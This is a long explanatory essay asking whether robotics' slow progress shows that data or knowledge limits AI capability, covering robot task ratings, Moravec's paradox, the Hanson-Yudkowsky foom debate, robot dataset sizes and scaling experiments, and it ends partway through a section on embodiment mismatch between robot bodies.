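# Does robotics' slow progress show that knowledge is the bottleneck in AI?

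## The argument from slow robots, and how it can mislead

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. It now shares most of its methods with the rest of artificial intelligence (AI), since both rely on neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Yet AI systems write software and answer hard exam questions, while few robots can clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. Robotics' lag is the gap between what AI does with text and code and what robots do on their own in the physical world, above all with their hands.

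Some people read the lag as a clue about AI as a whole. Text models learned from a vast stock of existing writing, and robots have nothing like it. If that is why robots are behind, perhaps AI becomes good at a domain only after somebody has gathered the knowledge of that domain. According to the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, general capability, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, is limited mainly by accumulated knowledge of each domain, which current systems get from data. The rival algorithm-bottleneck hypothesis is that the main limit is the learning algorithm, so a better learner would master new domains from little data. Even an excellent learner needs something to learn from, so both could be partly true, and the dispute is over which limit matters more.

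### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rated 14 concrete tasks on a five-level scale for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because those repeat scripted motions. They based each task's rating on the robot that did it best, whatever its shape.

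| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
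| Pilot deployment | Real-world use in a limited area or scope | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses; underwater navigation, for instance to inspect pipes |

Warehouse picking ranks at the top because of machines such as Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage compartments at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable. Underwater vehicles already do inspections that would otherwise need divers. One of them, Hydrus, costs $45,000 and works at depths down to 300 metres. At the other end of the scale, the closest thing to a furniture-building robot is a machine from Berkeley that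 positions one type of wooden plank while a person drives all the screws. Cooking robots have grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but apart from specialised kitchen appliances, none has made pasta or a salad.

Rivière and Denain define the cooking task to include learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations each. A robot could cook quite well and still fail at that, so the cooking rating partly measures how quickly the robot learns, which is one of the things in dispute.

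All three navigation tasks earned one of the two deployment ratings, but warehouse picking was the only one of the eleven industrial and household tasks to do so. Rivière and Denain trace the difference to how much error a task tolerates. A robot can stray 10 centimetres without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces to manage, and skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world. Robots succeed at manipulation, the handling of objects, where a company can design the surroundings to suit the machine. This isn't possible in homes, and most demonstrations show robots that trained for one task in one setting. Of these explanations, only the one about simulation has much to do with the supply of data.

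AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps by themselves, fail in roughly one attempt in three, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, according to a figure from the same index cited in Ticong (2026), *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. The two numbers come from different tasks with different standards of success, so the difference between them does not measure how far robots lag behind software. Like the Epoch ratings, though, they indicate that robots are behind.

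### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that people find skills like walking easy only because evolution had so long to develop them. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode, as he put it, "a billion years of experience" about the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

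Taken literally, that is an explanation in terms of stored knowledge. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, keeps the evolutionary idea but disputes what evolution stored. He estimates that the settings of the brain's synapses, the around 100 trillion connections between its cells, would fill about 100 terabytes. The human genome holds well under a gigabyte, so it has room only for the brain's layout, some basic instincts and a learning procedure, not a lifetime's worth of motor knowledge. Erdil also finds that current AI systems use at least as much computing power as brains and far more data. If people are still better at physical tasks, they must have better algorithms, which natural selection had a very long time to refine for old and vital skills such as grasping.

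So the same paradox can support either hypothesis, depending on what one thinks evolution gave us. Erdil, who calls his picture speculative, also gives data a large role. He expects AI to take over a task sooner if evolution has done little to optimise human performance at it and if a system can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. Language meets both conditions, which on his account is why fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. Since both factors favour language over robotics, their effects are hard to separate in the comparison that matters here.

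Others doubt that there is a paradox to explain. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither group interesting, so they focus on tasks where people and machines differ, and among those, whatever is easy for one will naturally seem hard for the other. Narayanan also warns that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when object recognition improved abruptly through ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s and had lacked suitable chips.

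This criticism doesn't affect the Epoch ratings, since robots do badly at furniture assembly whether or not a general law predicts it. It does weaken the assumption that the lag has a deep cause. On Narayanan's account, computer vision was not held back by missing knowledge or a missing learning principle, and there was no sign in its slow progress that it was about to speed up.

### How a robot learns a task

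The way roboticists now train robots helps explain why data came to look like the obstacle. A robot needs a program, called a policy, that turns what it senses into movements. Today the policy is usually a neural network, often trained by imitation learning. First a person performs the task by controlling the robot's arms directly, which is called teleoperation. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview with the designer of a set of robot challenges, describes somebody repeating one task this way hundreds of times. A computer records the robot's camera images and the person's commands at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until, given the images, it outputs nearly the same commands. After that, the network controls the robot without the person, continually using new camera images to choose the next movements.

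A robot can learn a single skill, with limited success, from a few hours of recordings. The company Physical Intelligence took up several of these challenges, including turning a key in a lock, and according to Rivière and Denain it reported collecting under nine hours of task-specific data for most of them. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, and took about five times as long as a person to turn the key. The company did not demonstrate the skill on other locks. Roboticists disagree about what it would take to get from a fragile skill learned in one place to a robot that can open doors in general.

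Those few hours also came on top of earlier training. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which Anthropic describes as pretrained policies that map camera images and an instruction directly to the motions of a robot arm. A pretrained network learns from a large, general body of images and text before it is trained on the robot recordings. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, traces the shift to pretraining through two Google systems. RT-1, from December 2022, used components built specifically for robot data. RT-2, from July 2023, started from a large model that already handled images and language, which Google then trained further to produce robot actions.

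A VLA thus gets some of its knowledge from the web. It can recognise a mug, or work out which object in a room belongs in the dishwasher. But as Lambert notes, language models don't provide the knowledge of how to drive a robot's motors so that the arm does what it should. That knowledge has to come from robots. He contrasts this with language, where developers can collect text that people wrote for other purposes, whereas "you can't really scrape datasets for robotics", so somebody has to make them. He called robotics a "litmus test" for the belief that enough data overcomes every other obstacle.

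### Content or architecture

The debate over what limits AI is older than any of these systems. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in June 2011, about whether a single AI could improve so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world within weeks, which they called "foom". LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records both exchanges. Much of the answer depended on a distinction between architecture, the general design of a mind, and content, the many particular pieces of knowledge and skills inside it.

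Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, argued that powerful discoveries about architecture are rare. He wrote that studies of innovation find most of the value in many small improvements, and that future machines would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". He drew on Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who had concluded from his own program Eurisko that a system learns faster the more it already knows. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gave an early statement of this view, the "Knowledge Principle" that to perform a complex task well, a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand. It did not lead to general AI, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate on the forum LessWrong, credits Yudkowsky on this point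 because he had expected the project to fail. Cyc's failure is evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but it is much weaker evidence that knowledge is unimportant, because a system might absorb it in some other way.

Yudkowsky argued that architecture mattered most. In his view, humans outcompete chimpanzees because they have a better design, and anything without that design cannot catch up by gathering more content. Hanson thought the advantage came from culture, which let people accumulate insights over generations. DeepMind, an AI laboratory, then built AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) stressed that the program had used no human games, and so had not needed the centuries of expert knowledge that were supposed to be a "bulwark" against rapid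 gains in many domains at once. Hanson replied that one narrow tool was weak evidence, since he had always allowed that such tools could advance quickly without much content.

If each domain needs its own store of knowledge, AI should improve domain by domain as people slowly collect that knowledge, and a breakthrough in mathematics would do little for plumbing. If a better learner can do without most of that store, one advance in algorithms could raise ability in many domains at roughly the same time. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, and he foresaw the reply that the real world is full of facts that are hard to learn however fast one thinks. Physical skill probably depends on such facts, like how slippery a particular plate is, which a robot can't work out by reasoning alone.

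Hanson's view only partly matches the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, because he used "content" to mean more than training data. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that intelligence rests on a large number of tools, most of them not fully general. Still, his side of the dispute is the natural precursor to the claim that slow robots reveal a shortage of knowledge.

Language models show how hard it is to judge such a dispute by a single success. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts GPT-4 as some evidence for Hanson, because its developers trained it on a large share of all human writing. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, drew nearly the opposite lesson from GPT-2 and GPT-3, that a very simple architecture with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised algorithms. Both descriptions are accurate, since a simple general learner absorbed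 an enormous quantity of human content. Yudkowsky's side had reason to expect the simple learner, and Hanson's had reason to expect that it would need the content.

### The argument in four premises

People who infer a knowledge bottleneck from robotics rarely spell out the steps. Put explicitly, the argument runs as follows.

1. Robots lag far behind AI systems that work with text and code.
2. Robots have far less usable training data than those systems.
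3. The shortage of data causes the lag.
4. A lag caused by missing data shows that knowledge limits general capability.

The Epoch ratings support the claim that robots lag, at least for manipulation. The claim that they have less data is also widely accepted. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, for instance, holds that the available robot data are not large or diverse enough to teach general behaviour. But this does not show that the shortage of data caused the slow progress, since robotics differs from text in many other ways.

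Here, a confounder is any factor other than data scarcity that could cause or increase robotics' lag. Confounders distort the argument in different ways, and these call for different remedies.

Expensive hardware could cause both the scarce data and the slow progress. If robots are expensive, few people own them and few recordings get made. Researchers also run fewer experiments, and each one takes longer. Inference Magazine contrasts this with language models, which can practise on a maths problem inside a computer, where an attempt costs little and failure is harmless. Researchers can also test a better training method for text entirely on a computer, while a better method for robots needs trials in the physical world. Scarce data and slow progress would then appear together even if extra data didn't help, which weakens the claim that the shortage causes the slow progress.

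Weak hands are a simpler reason to doubt the same claim, since they could hold robots back however much data anyone collected. An Inference Magazine essay argues that even a perfect learning algorithm with perfect simulations would not let today's robots do everything that people do, because robot hands are weak and feel very little. A reader commented that people quickly learn to operate unfamiliar robots remotely, and recalled a video of a robot tidying a messy house this way. This is an anecdote, but it suggests a good test. If a person can do a task through the same hands and cameras, the hands can't fully explain why the robot's policy fails at it. The test doesn't show whether the policy lacks data or learns badly.

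Slow progress might also cause the scarcity of data. If investors avoid robotics because it is slow, companies have less money for robots and for people to operate them, so they make fewer recordings. The correlation between little data and little progress would then be real, but the argument would have mistaken the effect for the cause. As early as 2023, however, Lambert said he was baffled by how much money was going into humanoid robots, so it is unclear how far this has happened.

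Poor evaluation introduces measurement error, which casts doubt on the premise that robots lag as far as they seem to. Testing a policy on a real robot is laborious because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains. Much of the evidence therefore consists of short, edited videos from the companies themselves, which make robots look more capable than they are. Errors can also go the other way, when a demanding task definition hides partial progress. Poor evaluation can also contribute to the lag itself, because if researchers cannot tell which of two policies is better, they will improve both more slowly.

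Embodiment mismatch can make recordings from one robot of little use to another. A robot's embodiment is its body, meaning its shape, joints and sensors and the commands it accepts. The claim that robots have less usable data therefore depends on what "usable" means, since the world may hold many hours of robot recordings of which any single machine can use only a few. The mismatch also complicates the final step of the argument. If the recordings exist but the policy cannot learn from them because the arm has a different length, it is not obvious that knowledge is what is missing, since a better learner might adjust for the difference.

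That last step would still be open to doubt even if every confounder were trivial. A system that fails for lack of data may be failing because it needs far more data than people, who need very little.

Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is likelier under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Slow progress in robotics therefore supports a knowledge bottleneck only if it would be less expected were the learning algorithm the main limit. That is difficult to show, because confounders such as expensive machines and clumsy hands would slow robotics down in either case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slow progress had a 90% chance of occurring if knowledge is the main limit and an 80% chance if the algorithm is. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability of a knowledge bottleneck from 50% to about 53%. The increase would be no bigger even if the lag were very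 large and well documented.

Observations with fewer rival explanations can be better evidence. One could keep the robot and the algorithm fixed and add recordings. If the robot clearly improved, that would support the claim that data scarcity causes some of the lag. It would help less in choosing between the hypotheses, because a learner that needs a great deal of data will improve with more of it whichever hypothesis is true. A better test of the hypotheses would keep the robot and the recordings fixed and change only the learning algorithm.

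## How much robot data exists and what adding more does

The argument from slow robots depends on there being a large shortage of robot data that slows progress. The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*, August 2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material that developers use to train a large vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings.

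### How tokens become years

Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Goldberg does not spell out how he turned tokens into time. He refers to commonly accepted conversion rates and cites a post on the social network X by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The calculation is easy to rebuild, though, with the rates that Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, uses for a similar comparison: about 1.3 tokens per word, and 300 words a minute for a decent adult reader. A year has roughly 526,000 minutes, so somebody who read day and night would get through 158 million words, or 205 million tokens. That gives

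years of reading = number of tokens ÷ 205 million

and 100,000 years comes to about 20 trillion tokens, which is a believable size for a modern training set.

The estimate varies widely with its inputs. Llama 2, an older language model from Meta, learned from 2 trillion tokens, or a little under 10,000 years of reading around the clock. At eight hours a day, it would take three times as long. Images are harder to convert into years because there is no standard speed for looking at one. Goldberg's editorial counts text and images together, but in an interview with UC Berkeley News, which appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he described the same 100,000 years as the time needed to read the text alone. It is safest to treat the figure as an order of magnitude.

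Since the robot dataset covered about one year, the gap can also be stated as a ratio. Goldberg (2025), in *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, calls it a 100,000-fold gap. In the editorial, he says that at current rates, collecting as much robot data as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years. He does not offer this as a forecast, and he spends most of the editorial on ways to go faster. Teleoperation alone would be far too slow, because an operator working eight hours produces only eight hours of data.

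### The largest robot datasets

The one-year figure soon went out of date. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), the company Generalist AI announced that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding more than 10,000 hours, or over a year of recordings, every week. It claimed more than half a million hours for its next model, GEN-1, according to the press report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. These are the company's own counts, and they include work by people wearing "data hands", pincers that record small movements and camera images, so at least some of the hours involved no robot.

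Other developers have less data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a policy trained on about 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of robot. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, used 30,000 hours in the final stage of training the model in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026). Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has saved 200,000 hours of data from its package-sorting machines.

| Collection | Hours | Years, day and night | Content |
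|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's π0 | about 10,000 | 1.1 | Robot data gathered in one year for the company's first general model |
| LingBot-VLA | about 20,000 | 2.3 | Two-armed robots of nine kinds |
| GE-Act 2.0, final stage | 30,000 | 3.4 | A mixture, more than half of it from one AgiBot robot |
| Ambi Robotics | 200,000 | 23 | Machines sorting packages |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | Work in homes, warehouses and workplaces |
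| GEN-1 | over 500,000 | 57 | The same company's later collection |
| YouTube | about 307 million | 35,000 | Videos with no record of motor commands |
| Goldberg's estimate for a vision-language model | about 877 million | 100,000 | Text and images |

Generalist's 57 years of data reduce Goldberg's gap from 100,000-fold to about 1,750-fold. If the company kept adding 10,000 hours a week, it would still need about 1,700 years to reach his total.

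### Reading time and handling time

All of these comparisons treat an hour of text as equal to an hour of robot data, but there is little reason to think that a language model learns as much from an hour of reading as a robot learns from an hour of washing dishes. At Sawtell-Rickson's rates, an hour of reading contains about 23,000 tokens. A robot that records ten images a second stores 36,000 an hour, but each image looks almost the same as the one before.

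*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post written in reply to Goldberg's argument, counts each image as one useful token. At that rate, a robot recording without pause would need about 6,300 years to match the 2 trillion tokens of Llama 2. The blogger multiplies by ten, because no robot does something worth recording every second, and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. The result is close to Goldberg's figure only by coincidence, since the target is a tenth as large and the conversion doesn't use reading speed. If an image were worth a hundred tokens, the same calculation would give 700 years.

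The blogger then estimates that a fleet of 1,000 robots would cut the 70,000 years to 70. Adding ten hours of simulated practice for every hour of robot data would cut that by a factor of ten, and adding ten hours of human video would do the same again, leaving 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. This assumes that the benefits of simulation and video multiply. The blogger concedes that they may not, and that the maths is partly "made-up". Neither source may help much if the hard part of robotics is the physics of contact between a gripper and an object.

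It is also unclear how much data a capable robot would need. Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models do, because he thinks their task is more complex. But VLAs get some knowledge from the web, so robot recordings don't have to supply it. The 100,000-year figure measures how much text and imagery developers have, and it would be a target for robotics only if robots learned at the same rate per hour of data.

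Robot data can be scarce in variety as well as quantity. Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million packages, and their 23 years of recordings are about twenty times what Physical Intelligence gathered for π0. The data has made the machines better at sorting packages and helped the company move on to stacking them, but it hasn't produced a robot that can clear a table, because it lacks diversity. The more than four million robot arms in the world's factories also provide little varied data, because few of their owners save any and most of the arms repeat one motion.

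YouTube's 35,000 years of video show people cooking, folding laundry and stacking cups in many different rooms. But imitation learning also needs the action that went with each image, which video doesn't record. Software can roughly track a hand on film, but Goldberg considers the result too imprecise for training and doubts that anyone will soon recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images.

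Varied recordings that include the actions are therefore scarce. Generalist's collection comes closest to supplying them in bulk, and the company said when announcing it that robotics is "no longer limited by data".

### What happens when people add data

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) tested how a policy for a single task improves as it sees more places and objects. The two tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and then setting the bottle on a coaster, and placing a computer mouse on its pad facing forward. For each task, people used a hand-held gripper to record 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different bottle or mouse in each environment. The researchers then trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these pairs of environment and object.

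The researchers tested every policy in eight new environments with new objects. Testers scored each step of the task on a scale of up to three points. They ran the competing policies in random order from identical starting positions so that their expectations wouldn't bias the scores. Over the whole project, the team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

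The results approximately followed a power law:

1 − score = β × (number of environments or objects)^α

Here β and α are constants that the researchers fit to the data, and α is negative, so the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks as variety grows. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, a survey of this research by Sartor and Thompson (2024), reports that α lay between −0.446 and −0.844, which means that doubling the variety cut the shortfall by between 27% and 44%. More repetitions in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs, performance levelled off at around 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair.

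Lin and colleagues used this to plan data collection for two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people gathered the recordings in one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time in places they had never seen. A small team can therefore overcome data scarcity in a day for narrow skills like these. Near-perfect performance would take longer. The fitted curve implies that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would require 1,191 pairs, but the team did not test this prediction, which extrapolates far beyond the six points used to fit the curve. The experiments also did not cover learning new tasks, which the team guessed would take data from thousands of tasks.

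Physical Intelligence ran a similar test with homes. It trained π0.5, a policy for household chores, on data from around 104 homes and tested it in others. Rivière and Denain report that it did almost as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes themselves. Data from more homes could therefore add only a little. Yet the robot often failed on its first try. Unfamiliar surroundings can't explain most of those failures, but too little training on the chores themselves could.

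In Physical Intelligence's challenges with keys and other household objects, knowledge from the web was of little use without earlier training on robot data. The company took an ordinary vision-language model and trained it only on the recordings of each task. It never completed any of them and got 9% of the way through on average. The model behind the company's 52% success rate, which had already trained on a large body of robot recordings, got 72% of the way.

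Generalist's GEN-0 experiments cover far more data. The company pretrained models on different fractions of its collection, then trained each further on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. Its main measure was prediction error, the difference between the movement a model predicted and the one a person made in recordings the model had not trained on. This error fell as a power law with the amount of pretraining data. Generalist later said it had shown "for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics", although Lin and colleagues had published scaling laws for robotics a year earlier.

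Prediction error is easy to measure, but it may be a poor guide to what a robot can do. Lin and colleagues found that it often failed to match real performance, so they used testers. Generalist therefore also ran real robots, and evaluators compared the models without knowing which one they were watching. More pretraining led to more successes, even with only 5.6 hours of task recordings. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task recordings. These results all come from a company that sells the models. Its prediction-error curves were also still falling, so by its own measurements more data would have helped further, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that data no longer limit robotics.

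LingBot-VLA (2026) succeeded steadily more often as its robot training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person recordings of people's activities. Each doubling of the data reduced the error by about the same amount, and robots trained further from these models also performed better. *UniWAM* (2026) reports the same pattern for a mixture of human and robot recordings.

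AgiBot ran the most detailed test of real-world performance. The company trained four versions of GE-Act 2.0 on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data, and had two of its robots attempt 100 tasks ten times with each version. The tasks included picking, pouring, stacking, wiping and closing zips, all with objects and rooms that were not in the training data. AgiBot did not train the models further for the test.

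| Training data in the final stage | Success, robot G1-OP | Success, robot G2-90D |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 31.1% |

Almost every kind of skill improved. The G1-OP never managed to straighten objects with 5,000 hours or fewer, but succeeded 30% of the time with 30,000. Skills with more recordings also tended to succeed more often. In AgiBot's fit, ten times as many hours of a skill was associated with about seven times higher odds of success, the difference between a 20% success rate and one of roughly 63%. The robots failed all 240 attempts at zips, for which the company had only 16.4 hours of recordings, though AgiBot also describes zips as mechanically demanding. This comparison between skills is weaker evidence than the table, since people may record the easier skills more often.

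The table has two weaknesses. AgiBot stopped training each model after one pass through its data or when it reached the computing limit, so the versions with more data may also have had more computation. All four versions also started from components already trained on tens of thousands of hours of video and robot movement, so even the version given 300 hours of data had learned much more than it could have from those hours alone.

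For the G1-OP, a hundredfold increase in data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, or 13.5 points for each factor of ten. If each further tenfold increase added the same amount, the robot would need around 47,000 years of recordings to reach 100%. At the steeper slope between the last two versions, it would need about 1,300 years. Neither number is a forecast, since success rates don't rise in straight lines, but the gap between them indicates how little anyone can infer about the amount of data a reliable robot needs.

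Developers measured all the largest curves on their own systems. Sartor and Thompson, of the Technical University of Munich and MIT, searched 327 papers for experiments that varied data, model size or computing power. They found that robots improve along power laws, and faster than language models do. The comparison with language is loose, because they measured robots by success at tasks, while the standard results for language measure errors in predicting text. Only 13% of the papers contained such an experiment, and researchers may be more likely to publish one when extra data helped. Still, the results show improvement with scale across many laboratories, robots and tasks.

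### Walking and the free supply of practice

Simulation provides a rough natural experiment because it makes data plentiful for some skills but not others. A simulator computes how bodies move under gravity, friction and the force of motors. A policy can control a virtual robot in the simulator, receive a score for walking without falling, and be adjusted to score higher through reinforcement learning. Teleoperation yields at most 24 hours of data per robot per day, whereas adding computers increases the amount of simulated practice. If scarce data hold robots back, skills that they can practise in simulation should have advanced faster.

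Goldberg writes that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for manipulation. SkildAI pretrains on huge numbers of simulated robots of many shapes, and has demonstrated robots that keep going with jammed motors or missing limbs. Legged robots have progressed even though they also use motors, batteries and cameras, and can also fall over and break. This counts against the idea that physical machines are slow to improve however much practice they get.

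Walking and handling objects differ in more than the amount of data available, which weakens this as evidence for data scarcity. Rivière and Denain pointed out that navigation tolerates larger errors, involves no contact forces and transfers better from simulation. The point about contact fits wheeled robots and drones better than legged ones, whose feet push against the ground at every step. But a foot usually meets one firm surface, while a hand has to deal with things as different as cloth, glass and wet plates.

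These differences also help determine how much useful data there is. Simulated practice is plentiful for walking because the physics is simple enough to simulate. That simplicity probably makes walking easier to learn too, so it could explain both the plentiful data and the quick progress. Handling objects depends heavily on tiny changes in friction and on how materials bend, which engineers can hardly measure, let alone model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Policies trained in simulation therefore perform worse when they control real robots, a loss called the sim-to-real gap.

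Developers could generate as many hours of simulated manipulation as they do of simulated walking. The data would contain every action and could vary endlessly, but robots trained on it would still learn the wrong physics. The contrast with walking is therefore evidence against the idea that robots simply need more hours of data, though they may need more accurate data. Some simulated practice does help with manipulation when real recordings accompany it. The blog reply to Goldberg describes an experiment by Nvidia and others that combined ten real demonstrations of a task with about 1,000 simulated ones.

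How much error a task tolerates affects how much data a robot needs to learn it, so these two explanations for slow progress overlap. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), researchers trained policies to insert a peg, stack blocks and roll a ball, and the failure rate in each task fell as a power law as they added demonstrations. When they varied the precision the task required, the logarithm of the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given success rate was linear in 1/(P − c), where P describes the precision and c is a constant for each task. On that curve, the number of demonstrations needed grows without limit as P approaches c. An amount of data that is enough for a forgiving task may therefore be too little for a precise one.

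### The debate over whether data will solve robotics

In May 2025, roboticists at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in Atlanta debated the motion that data will solve robotics and automation. Science Robotics published the debate as Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the arguments.

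Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for using data. Rus said that equations describe controlled settings well but fail outside them, and that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry. Her group puts sensors on volunteers to record their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure while they cook. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from many tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, a skill engineers previously had to program by hand.

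Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL replied that robotics differs from language because real data are scarce, simulators are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems that work until they suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where people could get hurt. Frank Park of Seoul National University said engineers can build principles of motion and force into a robot so that it doesn't have to learn them from examples. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining data with physical models, and mentioned robots trained on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physical model could have predicted.

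Goldberg, who chaired the debate, expects the data-driven approach to win eventually but disagrees about the timing. He wants companies to combine learned policies with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, so that robots become useful enough to sell and then gather data as they work. Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's sorting machines already do this, with people stepping in when the machines get stuck. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in the approach.

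*Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post about the debate, credits the recent surge in robot learning to two inventions that made recording data cheap: ALOHA, a low-cost teleoperation system, and UMI, the hand-held gripper that Lin and colleagues used. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. If this is right, expensive equipment was one reason for the shortage of data.

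The speakers mostly disagreed about where a robot's knowledge should come from. The equations that Park and Kaelbling would build in are also knowledge, which physicists and engineers worked out over centuries. If their approach worked better, that would weaken the case for collecting ever more recordings, but it would not show that a better general learner could do without domain knowledge.

### What a rising curve proves

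When researchers add data without changing the robot or the training method, and the robot succeeds more often, they show that more data alone can improve it. The experiments by Lin and colleagues support this well for narrow tasks, and those by Generalist and AgiBot make it likely for broad ones. This partly supports the claim that a shortage of data causes robotics' lag, but it doesn't establish how much of the lag would disappear with more data, because other limits can hold robots back at the same time.

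Some of the same experiments found such limits. In the GEN-0 tests, a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. When Lin and colleagues enlarged the part of the network that processes images but kept the same recordings, the water-pouring score rose from 0.66 to 0.90. When they trained the largest version without first training it on ordinary images, the score fell to 0.03. In AgiBot's tests, the G2-90D supplied less than 2% of the training data but did better than the G1-OP at shaking and stirring, apparently because its wider gripper could hold large cups.

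AgiBot also changed the training method while keeping the data the same. Its model first predicts how the scene will look, then works out the movements that would produce that result. A task often has several correct solutions, so the model may predict a different one from the one recorded, and training on the mismatched pair interferes with learning. AgiBot had the model generate several predictions and trained it only on the one that best matched the recording. Success at picking up a small block rose from 12% (3 of 25 attempts) to 40% (10 of 25), and success across four other objects rose from 22.5% to 37.5%. With so few attempts at the block, the size of that improvement is uncertain.

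## Why data from one body may not serve another

The largest robot datasets combine hours of recordings from different machines. These totals can overstate how much useful data any one robot has, because of embodiment mismatch, the differences between two bodies that make data from one less useful for the other. To measure the loss, one can train one policy on another body's recordings of a task and a second on the same number of recordings from the robot's own body, then compare how well they perform the task on that robot.

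### How bodies differ

Robots differ most visibly in their joints and hands. A long, heavy arm can't always reach an object from the same angle as a short one, and a two-fingered gripper can't copy a grasp that needs five fingers. Cameras vary in number, position and lens, so two robots receive different images of the same scene.

Robots also differ in how often they take commands. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested a Physical Intelligence policy on several robots. Most took 50 commands a second, but an industrial arm called the UR5e took only 20. The policy produces 50 commands at a time, which cover one second of movement on most of the robots but two and a half seconds on the UR5e.

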